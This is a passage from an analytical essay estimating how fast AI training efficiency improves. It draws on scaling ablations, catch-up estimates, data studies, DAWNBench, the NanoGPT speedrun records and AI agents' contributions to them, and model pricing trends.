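The first two changes account for 88% of the total when counted in doublings. If the remaining 2.6-fold saving were spread evenly over 2012 to 2023, efficiency would have doubled only about once every eight years. This fits the new-method explanation well, in which rare design changes bring most of the progress and refinements add little in between. But the savings from the Transformer, introduced in 2017, kept growing for years because developers kept training larger models.

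The 2023 figures are extrapolated far beyond the experiments, which used fewer than 10¹⁸ operations, compared with a 2023 budget of about 10²². When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in scaling between the two designs by 25%, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold. An earlier version of their study extrapolated to larger budgets and reported a total gain of more than 20,000-fold. They did not test improvements in data, and their LSTM might have scaled better with more careful tuning.

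*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson 2025) reports similar results from another team. On a small version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, three improvements that work at any scale together gave a saving of about 3.5-fold. For the Transformer at large scale, the team used an estimate of 10- to 50-fold from other research. Tom Davidson of Forethought objected that algorithmic progress hadn't slowed even though few laboratories could afford the largest runs, which suggests that smaller experiments are enough to find good ideas. Josephson replied that leading laboratories' "small" experiments are now large by the standards of a few years ago.

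If much of the progress depends on scale, it should look slower when computation is held fixed. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* makes this comparison using figures from the earlier version of Gundlach's study. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency doubled about every 7 months with actual computing budgets, but about every 13 months with computation held at 10¹⁸ operations. Most of the gain at fixed computation came from the Transformer. In 2026, the same research group estimated progress since 2019 at about 1.6-fold a year with data and model size fixed, or a doubling about every 18 months, which is slightly slower than the long-run rate in image recognition.

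Even the smaller refinements may depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues assume that mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each word, cut computation by a factor of 2 at every scale. Forethought cites two studies that found larger savings, 7-fold and 20-fold, which grew with the amount of computation used.

### How the baseline can create or hide a slowdown

When an innovation's value depends on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method the analyst uses for comparison. In Gundlach's experiments, the part of the loss that training can reduce fell in proportion to computation to the power −0.067 for the LSTM and −0.093 for the Transformer. If a Transformer uses computation *C*, an LSTM therefore needs an amount proportional to

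$$C^{0.093/0.067} \approx C^{1.39}$$

to match it. Dividing by *C* gives the Transformer's advantage, which grows like *C* to the power 0.39. If developers increase *C* 4-fold in a year without any new ideas, efficiency measured against the LSTM rises 1.7-fold. Measured against last year's Transformer, it doesn't rise at all.

Now suppose researchers also find improvements that work equally well at any scale, but these improvements get smaller each year and stop after year 3. In year 5, growth in computing slows as well.

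| Year | Growth in computation | Gain from new ideas | Doubling time measured against the Transformer | Doubling time measured against the LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4-fold | 2-fold | 12 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 4-fold | 1.5-fold | 21 months | 8 months |
| 3 | 4-fold | 1.2-fold | 46 months | 10 months |
| 4 | 4-fold | none | no progress | 15 months |
| 5 | 1.5-fold | none | no progress | 53 months |

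The LSTM baseline hides most of the decline in new ideas. In year 4 there are no new ideas, yet efficiency still seems to double every 15 months, about as fast as in image recognition. In year 5 the same baseline creates a slowdown that a decline in new ideas can't explain, because there were already none in year 4.

In a similar example from Gundlach and colleagues, a series of growing Transformers with mixture-of-experts layers improves by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs and by 0% against ordinary Transformers. A steady exponential trend against an old baseline is therefore weak evidence that researchers are still finding improvements at a steady rate.

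### Catching up with existing models

Estimates based on recent models are much higher. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* covers models from 2023 to 2025. It tracks the least training computation that any model had needed to reach each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks. The headline rates of 16- and 60-fold a year mean that the required computation halves every two or three months.

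These rates are especially relevant to early gains because each series starts with the first model in the data to reach a score. The table lists the nine scores that the post gives any weight, ordered by how long each series lasted.

| Score | Period | Annual fall in computation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | March 2023 to August 2025 | 15.7-fold |
| 15 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 10.9-fold |
| 20 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 8.6-fold |
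| 10 | March 2023 to April 2024 | 70-fold |
| 25 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210-fold |
| 30 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 16.6-fold |
| 35 | January to September 2025 | 25.9-fold |
| 40 | January to September 2025 | 16.5-fold |
| 45 | February to September 2025 | 30,000-fold |

All three series that lasted more than two years show slower progress than any of the shorter ones. This is expected if the required computation falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score. The pattern is somewhat more striking because the series for the three lowest scores begin with GPT-4, which scored 21.5 and was far more capable than necessary. That should have made later progress towards those scores look faster.

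But this evidence is fragile. Short series are noisier. The series for a score of 10 has only three record-setting models, and removing one of them lowers the rate from 70-fold to about 1.2-fold a year. The shorter series are also mostly more recent, so progress may simply have sped up over time. Three more series, for scores of 50 to 60, show slower progress, but each covers less than two months and contains only two record-setting models.

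A comparison of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba supports the high rates. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training computation. At that rate, the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves in a little over two months.

Part of the speed comes from work that the estimate leaves out. Developers can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which is called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of an earlier model, BERT, with 3% of its training computation. That 3% excludes the computation used to train BERT, much as the final training of a new KataGo network excludes years of self-play. A regulator can therefore use catch-up rates to judge how quickly a capability will spread, but would underestimate the computation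 needed to reach it first.

The post's estimates also count a model that reasons at length before answering as more efficient, even though each answer takes more computation. A commenter objected that newer models are more likely to have been tuned for the benchmarks, but agreed that catch-up is much faster than 3-fold a year.

In a 2026 review, Epoch AI found that published intervals for efficiency gains ranged from 1.1- to 300-fold a year. Some estimates fit a line through a handful of models, while others depend on formulas with doubtful assumptions. As a check, Epoch AI compared GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a 2025 model that used about the same computation and performed much better on a broad knowledge test. That comparison implies gains of 2- to 5-fold a year.

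None of these estimates fully covers post-training, the stage in which developers teach a finished language model to reason or follow instructions. Epoch AI puts the gain from early reasoning models at roughly 10-fold on some benchmarks, but developers publish too little about the computation involved for anyone to establish a trend. Anson Ho, who wrote the review, thinks progress may have sped up in recent years but isn't sure how fast it was before. The 3-fold rate for 2012 to 2023 and the 16-fold rate for 2023 to 2025 measure different things, so comparing them can't show whether progress sped up.

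### How much comes from better data

Language models also improve when developers choose better training text. Beren (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that better data explains most of what researchers call algorithmic progress. According to Beren, developers mostly trained larger models on more data from 2022 to 2024, and changes to designs and training methods have started to matter more since then. If so, the contribution of algorithmic ideas has grown instead of fading, but the statistical fits can't confirm this because the formula that Ho and colleagues used doesn't distinguish between better data and better use of the same data.

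Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the claim by training small models on combinations of training recipes and text collections. They chose one publicly known recipe and one public collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ran from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's. The earliest collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, while the latest came from a much larger crawl of the web, filtered by a program trained to recognise useful text. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

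| What changed from 2019 to 2025 | Total saving | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | 12-fold | 1.51-fold |
| Recipe only | 3.7-fold | 1.24-fold |
| Both | about 15-fold | 1.57-fold |

The 15-fold figure comes from compounding the joint annual rate over six years, and is far below the 44-fold saving that multiplying the first two rows would give. Patel and Han report that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent, but they base this on benchmark scores, where the effects are roughly additive. The gains overlap considerably when measured in computation, as they did in Gundlach's ablations.

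The joint rate is a doubling about every 18 months, the same as the 2026 estimate with data fixed. The match is partly a coincidence, since only the joint rate includes gains from better data. Still, both figures suggest that small models have improved far more slowly than the estimates for leading models imply.

Progress was also uneven. The Pile, a large collection from after 2019, did worse than the Reddit-based one, probably because its patents, legal opinions and scientific papers don't help much with these benchmarks. The results therefore depend on the benchmark, and quite different text might have done better on a coding test. Patel and Han expect filtering to matter less for large models, which have more capacity to learn from worse text and need more text overall.

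The easy gains from data could well run out, because most of the collections Patel and Han tested are selections from the same crawl of the web, and researchers can improve the selection only so far. New text from paid experts or other models could extend the supply, but Patel and Han did not test it.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) favours the view that machine learning researchers get close to the best achievable efficiency soon after they start working on something, unless an entirely new approach appears. The alternative view is that a large stock of improvements takes thousands of person-years to find. The post favours the first view because it estimates that changes to the core learning method of language models since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself, have improved efficiency less than 10-fold in total.

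The post also describes how gains from adapting software to particular hardware might fade. Optimising a hasty first version could make training perhaps 20 times cheaper, but after many months of work only about a 3-fold gain might remain. These figures are guesses by someone with no experience of training language models. They illustrate the wasteful-first-run explanation on a small scale. Developers must repeat the work whenever they change hardware.

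### Researchers, computing power and AI's own share

Effort in language modelling has grown so quickly that even steady progress would mean ideas are getting harder to find. Gundlach and colleagues cite growth of about 4.1-fold a year in the computation used to train notable models. Ho and Whitfill's figures imply that OpenAI's research input (staff and computing combined) has grown about 3.2-fold a year since late 2022.

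If efficiency rose 3-fold every year over the same period, each doubling of efficiency took about 3 times as much input as one a year earlier, and about 30 times as much as one three years earlier. So easy gains could be running out rapidly without any visible slowdown. But OpenAI's growth probably overstates how fast effort has grown across the field.

Estimates of the returns to research effort, *r*, vary widely with the assumed rate of efficiency growth. Ho and Whitfill assume that efficiency rises 3-fold a year and get an *r* of just under 1. The same calculation gives about 0.4 if efficiency rises 1.6-fold a year and about 2 if it rises 10-fold.

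Gundlach's results also show that existing ideas such as the Transformer become more valuable as computing power grows. If training budgets stopped growing, measured progress could slow sharply even if researchers had as many good ideas as before.

AI systems now also do some of the research, which makes research effort harder to measure. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 2% a year earlier. This covers only one product, and producing code is only part of research. If AI does a growing share of the work, staff numbers increasingly understate research effort and make *r* look too high. The work AI adds may raise efficiency less than its volume suggests, because experiments still need computing power. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI,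 Phil Trammell argued that the difficulty of dividing and recombining work could limit progress even with millions of automated researchers.

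## Public contests and prices that follow a target from the start

In a public contest with a fixed target, the organisers publish every record with its date, so the early gains are visible. DAWNBench was such a contest for image recognition, and the NanoGPT speedrun is an ongoing one for language models. The prices of commercial models are a rougher measure of early gains.

### DAWNBench

In Stanford University's DAWNBench contest, which began in late 2017, entrants competed to train a network to 93% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet as quickly or as cheaply as possible. The cost is usually reported to have fallen 184-fold in about a year, from $2,323 to $12.60. The contest's leaderboard also lists an October 2017 entry that cost $1,112.64, and measured from that entry the fall is 88-fold.

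Accounts of the contest disagree about dates, but most of the fall in cost clearly came in the first round, which closed on 20 April 2018 according to *DAWNBench v1 Deep Learning Benchmark Results* (Petrik, 2018). By then, a team from the teaching group fast.ai had reached the target for $25, as described in *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25; and CIFAR10 for USD 0.26* (Howard, 2018). The cost had started at $1,112.64, so it had halved about every five weeks. The last halving, to $12.60, took roughly six months. If the April figure is instead the $49.30 that the leaderboard gives for one of Google's entries, the cost halved about every six weeks until April and about every three months afterward.

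Cheaper cloud time explains little of this. The October 2017 entry ran for 244 hours at about $4.56 an hour. A Google entry from April 2018 ran for 9 hours at $6.59 an hour, so the total cost fell 19-fold even though the hourly price rose. Google's entry also trained a smaller network, ResNet-50, which needs about a third as many operations per image as the ResNet-152 used in the first entry. The remaining saving, roughly 6-fold, reflects newer chips, better use of them and any change in the length of training.

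New network designs contributed less. Google also trained AmoebaNet-D, a design found by automated search, on the same type of machine at the same hourly price, and it cost 16% less than ResNet-50. In *An Analysis of DAWNBench v1, a Time-to-Accuracy Benchmark for Deep Learning* (2018), Stanford DAWN removed components from the top entry on CIFAR10, a smaller image dataset, and found that the entry's speed depended on low-precision arithmetic, chips built for that arithmetic, and a learning-rate schedule that made large batches workable. Most of DAWNBench's rapid early gains therefore came from choosing a smaller existing network and using newer hardware well, and very little came from algorithmic progress.

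The contest also timed trained networks as they classified CIFAR10 pictures. On Stanford DAWN's later leaderboard, the best time fell 12-fold from October 2017 to November 2018, but only another 18% by April 2019. It then fell 5-fold in seven months, when Huawei entered a system with specialised software for running trained networks. Before that drop, the slowdown would have made the contest look mature.

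### The NanoGPT speedrun

The speedrun removes the hardware problem because contestants always use eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. They train a small language model on a fixed collection of web text, and the fastest program to reach a loss of 3.28 holds the record. The target comes from AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's replication of GPT-2, which took 45 minutes. According to an organisers' note preserved in Trendshift's *Modded-NanoGPT*, Karpathy's program was meant to replicate GPT-2, not to train efficiently, and many of the techniques that beat it were already standard.

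Jordan, Bernstein, Rappazzo and colleagues (2024) keep the official list of records in *Modded-NanoGPT*. The table groups neighbouring records and gives the time set by the last one in each group.

| Record | Date | Minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 May 2024 | 45.0 | GPT-2 replication |
| 2 | 6 June 2024 | 31.4 | Tuned learning rate, newer encoding of word positions |
| 3–4 | 4–11 October 2024 | 22.3 | Muon, a new optimiser, then improvements to it |
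| 5 | 14 October 2024 | 15.2 | Several newer design choices inside the network |
| 6–7 | 18 October 2024 | 12.0 | Muon's work shared among chips, newer version of the PyTorch library |
| 8–9 | 3–6 November 2024 | 8.2 | Separate input and output word tables, shortcut connections |
| 10–11 | 8–10 November 2024 | 7.2 | Lower-precision numbers, more shortcuts, doubled learning rate |
| 12 | 19 November 2024 | 5.03 | FlexAttention, a new PyTorch tool |
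| 13 | 24 November 2024 | 4.66 | Attention span that grows during training |
| 14–17 | 4–17 December 2024 | 3.57 | Extra word vectors in the attention layers, faster code |
| 18–19 | 4–13 January 2025 | 3.142 | Tighter limit on outputs, 8-bit arithmetic in the last layer |
| 20–21 | 16–26 January 2025 | 2.933 | Attention and optimiser changes, smaller batches |
| 21 again | 24 May 2025 | 3.014 | Same program under new timing rules and software |
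| 22–24 | 24–30 May 2025 | 2.966 | Faster communication between chips |
| 25–27 | 13–18 July 2025 | 2.817 | Newer PyTorch, batches aligned with documents, faster matrix code |
| 28–33 | 23 August–15 September 2025 | 2.565 | Faster attention software, a dropped layer, faster data loading |
| 34–39 | 18–30 September 2025 | 2.447 | Small design changes, less frequent updates of some parameters |
| 40–41 | 4–24 October 2025 | 2.345 | Early layers' output subtracted before prediction, variant of Muon |
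| | 14 December 2025 | 2.147 | Change to attention that allowed fewer training steps |
| 77 | by March 2026 | 1.43 | Last of 36 records after number 41 |
| | May 2026 | 1.353 | Adjustable correction to attention outputs |
| | June 2026 | 1.289 | Changes found by an AI system |

The later times come from ClassicLarry (2025), in *New WR 128.8s*, METR (2026), djdumpling (2026), in *modded nanoGPT WR*, and Wang (2026).

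### Halving times in successive half-years

The halving times below correct for the timing rules introduced in 2025. The last column applies the constant-effort version of the Jones equation with β = 1.2, fitted to the total gain by the end of 2024.

| Half-year | Fall in training time | Halving time | Constant-effort prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 8.8-fold | 2 months | 3 months |
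| January–June 2025 | 1.24-fold | 20 months | 8 months |
| July–December 2025 | 1.38-fold | 13 months | 14 months |
| January–June 2026 | 1.67-fold | 8 months | 19 months |

The first half-year's gains came in roughly its last two and a half months. Nobody set a record between 6 June and 4 October 2024, and then the record time halved about every 26 days until 17 December, almost exactly the published rate for Dota 2.

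For the next 18 months, the equation correctly predicts a 2.8-fold gain but gets the timing wrong. It predicts steadily slowing progress, whereas progress in the contest nearly stopped and then sped up. The split between the last two half-years is approximate, because a record set in late December 2025 would move some of the gain into the earlier one. Together, though, the two half-years have a halving time of 10 months, half that of early 2025.

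A commenter on *How the NanoGPT speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* recalled the impression during the pause that the contest had saturated after a 15-fold gain in about eight months. The post describes the burst of records that showed it had not.

The picture changes again when the records are counted instead of the months.

| Records | Average fall in time per record |
|---|---|
| 2–11 | 17% |
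| 12–21 | 9% |
| 22–31 | 1.3% |
| 32–41 | 1.2% |
| 42–77 | 1.4% |

Epoch AI's *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* found that in 25 categories of video-game speedrunning, the improvement from each new record shrinks as a power law in the number of earlier records. Improvements in the NanoGPT records shrank sharply up to number 21 but have stayed about the same size since. Some very small gains are missing from the records, because a change to the learning method counts only if repeated runs show that it still reaches the target loss. Contestants also sometimes bundle several changes into one record, so records don't all represent the same amount of work.

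The simplest random-search model fails much more badly. If every idea were an independent draw for the whole program, 21 records would take about 700 million draws, far more than anyone tested. The version with many parts does better. If the program has 50 parts that contestants can improve separately, 81 improvements need only seven or eight tries per part, or fewer than 400 in all. The number 50 is only an illustration, but the records do touch nearly every part of the program, and a program with many separate parts can keep yielding small improvements long after the first rush.

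### New ideas, borrowed ideas and engineering

METR used an AI model to classify the first 77 records by where their main idea came from. Imported techniques accounted for a 6.7-fold gain, adapted techniques for 3.0-fold, and ideas invented in the contest for 1.6-fold. Only one of the first 20 records relied mainly on an invented idea, compared with a third of the later ones.

That one was Muon, which cut the time by 21% when it was introduced and which developers later used to train large commercial models such as Kimi K2. Among the later inventions, record 58 let attention heads work in pairs, and record 62 added stored vectors for pairs of neighbouring words. Many other records came from tuning or engineering. For example, record 18 changed one number from 30 to 15, and record 25 was a software upgrade.

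*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives a rough estimate of the time saved by each change during the burst in the summer and autumn of 2025. The savings add up to about 19 seconds for machine-learning changes and 9 for engineering ones. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates a greater imbalance over the whole contest, with almost all of the gain coming from doing fewer operations and only about 1.1-fold from running them faster. The original program was already well engineered, so there was less to gain from speeding up its operations. The contest's times are therefore a reasonable stand-in for training efficiency, unlike DAWNBench's prices.

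A second, medium track uses a model almost three times the size, and its large early gain came from work already done on the small track. Its baseline took 5.8 hours. In January 2025 the first record cut that to 29.3 minutes, a 12-fold gain, by scaling up the program that contestants had spent the previous months improving on the small track. The next six records took three months and added about 20%. Without that history, the medium track would look like an extreme case of easy gains running out.

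*Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* describes a contest that has started in much the same way. Contestants train a model for data in tables, and the record time has already fallen from 74 minutes to 55 seconds, an 81-fold speedup. The winning program uses 22 times fewer training datasets than the baseline.

Not all of the gains carry over to larger models. Jordan and colleagues scaled the October 2024 program up to 1.5 billion parameters, where it was 2.5 times cheaper than Karpathy's replication. On the small model, the same program was more than three times faster than the baseline.

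### What each per cent cost in work

The speedrun is one of the few cases where someone has tried to measure the effort behind the gains. For a second study, METR (2026) interviewed two leading contributors and had an AI model estimate the working hours behind each record. The total to April 2026 was about 1,650 hours, or $250,000 at $150 an hour. Up to record 19, a 1% improvement cost about $200 in labor. After that it cost about $2,500, and that cost stayed flat while training time halved from three minutes to one and a half.

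With β = 1.2, the work needed for each per cent of improvement should have more than doubled over that last stretch. METR's data imply a β near zero there, although METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. The Jones equation does not predict a sudden 12-fold jump followed by a plateau. The jump is better explained by a stock of ready-made techniques running out. By the same estimates, each per cent of improvement took about eight times as much work when the technique was invented as when it was imported, not counting the original research behind the imported techniques.

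The value of *r* depends heavily on where the count begins. Cumulative spending rose about fivefold between record 19 and April 2026, while speed rose about 2.3-fold, so *r* is roughly 0.5 over that period. But the cost per percent improvement stayed flat after record 19, which on its own would suggest that ideas weren't getting harder to find.

If the number of hours per cent stayed constant, the pauses and spurts in the contest came from changes in effort. At 16 hours per cent, contributors would have put in about 340 hours in the first half of 2025 and about 820 in the first half of 2026. Nobody logged those hours, and these estimates are inferred from the speed of progress, so they can't confirm that effort changed. Better AI tools may also have made each hour more productive.

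The effort data are weak. The AI model's estimates matched the contributors' own poorly on the six records where METR could compare them, and METR scaled the estimates up by 58% because they were too low on average. The total also leaves out about 500 hours that one contributor spent over a year thinking and chatting about ideas. Both contributors said that remaining ideas were getting harder to find, but that their tools and intuition had improved enough to offset this.

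djdumpling gives a close view of what searching a well-worked program is like. A team of three students tried a couple of dozen changes in spring 2026, and one of them became a record, saving 0.6 seconds. Four newer optimisers failed because they rely on slow-moving averages that need more steps than the whole run contains. Other changes did save time on each step but forced the software to recompile, which cost more than they saved. The change that worked added a small correction to the attention layers and left everything else alone. A replacement has to beat a part that experts have tuned for months, whereas an addition only has to be better than nothing. This is the interaction between parts that McNerney and colleagues built into their model, and it suggests why progress can continue after most replacements have stopped working.

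### AI agents in the speedrun

In 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* gave AI agents 19 tasks based on known records, and the agents struggled to reproduce the improvements even with hints. Agents have since set new records, and METR's first study lists four that the official history credits jointly to an AI system and a human. None of the four relied on a deep new idea, but neither did most human records of the time. One of the systems, Station, found that the compiled program had been ignoring a setting for months.

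For its second study, METR let six models work alone, starting from record 78, with budgets of up to $10,000 each. Opus 4.8 gained the most, about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1%. At the human rate, those gains would have cost a few thousand dollars. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 found nothing that survived retesting. For the newer models, each doubling of spending brought a roughly similar gain, as in random search. Much of their work was tuning, and the contest's maintainer would have rejected some of the changes because they fitted the exact target too closely.

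Prime Intellect ran 153 attempts with 18 models on a related contest for optimisers. In May 2026 its agents cut training to 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990. Prime Intellect reports that the agents were very good at sweeping through settings and combining known methods, but needed new human records to keep improving.

A month later, a system built by the company Recursive cut the main record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds. At METR's rate, that 3% gain equals about $7,500 of human work. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* also reports a 1.3-fold speed-up in a newer contest for small language models, ten times the gain in the speedrun. One pair of results can't establish much, but it fits the easy-gains view, which predicts that the same system would gain more on a newer target than on an old one.

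Agents matter to whether early gains fade mostly because they add a new source of effort. If they make it easy to test every setting, the gains from tuning should run out sooner, and the pace of later gains will depend more on new ideas.

### The cost of matching GPT-2

Prices for OpenAI's full-size GPT-2 go back to 2019, long before any contest. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), says that training the model cost about $43,000 that year and that beating its score cost $73 in January 2026. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

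The cost of matching GPT-2 fell faster after 2024 than before. Karpathy's 2024 replication cost $672, a 64-fold fall over the first five years. Computing became about 10 times cheaper per operation in that time, so everything else contributed only about a 6-fold fall, equivalent to halving the cost roughly every two years. From 2024 to January 2026, the cost fell another 9-fold on the same kind of chip, halving at least every seven or eight months. Many of the later improvements came from the speedrun. The two replications used different tests for matching GPT-2, so the comparison is rough.

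Still, the timing doesn't fit the idea that gains simply fade as a target ages. The target was five years old when the faster progress began, and language-model researchers had already gone far beyond it. The new factor was that people were competing to reach it using few resources, and they could draw on techniques others had developed over several years.

### Prices for using language models

Epoch AI's 2025 study of what developers charge for using their models found that prices fell much faster. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell about 40-fold a year. Across tasks and performance levels, prices fell 9- to 900-fold a year, halving every four months at the slowest rate and every five weeks at the fastest. The fastest declines began after January 2024, so they covered short periods, which is also a weakness of the catch-up estimates for training.

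A price can fall without any gain in efficiency. Suppose a company has no competitors and charges $4 for answers that cost it $1 to produce. When competitors arrive, it cuts the price 3.2-fold, to $1.25, but each answer takes as much computation as before. Early prices are especially likely to include a margin like this, because the first company to offer a capability has no rivals yet.

Newer chips and smaller models also lower prices. A developer can train a small model for longer than would otherwise make sense, which raises the cost of training but reduces the computation needed for each answer. With enough customers, this saves money overall. If the small model is distilled from a larger one, its price also leaves out the cost of training the larger model. Price declines from these sources are therefore weak evidence of how fast training efficiency is improving.

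The ARC Prize Foundation publishes the cost per task on ARC-AGI-1, a test of visual puzzles. In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 88% at an estimated $4,500 a task. A year later GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 a task, about 390 times less. That is equivalent to the cost halving every six weeks, similar to the rate in DAWNBench's first half-year.

The starting price was high because OpenAI had o3 produce 1,024 answers to each puzzle. With six answers, the same model scored 76% using 1/172 of the computation, so nearly all of the cost went to the last 12 points. If OpenAI had published only the cheaper run, the series would have begun at around $26 a task, and a later model would have needed to match that run's score for about 7 cents a task for the price to fall by the same factor.
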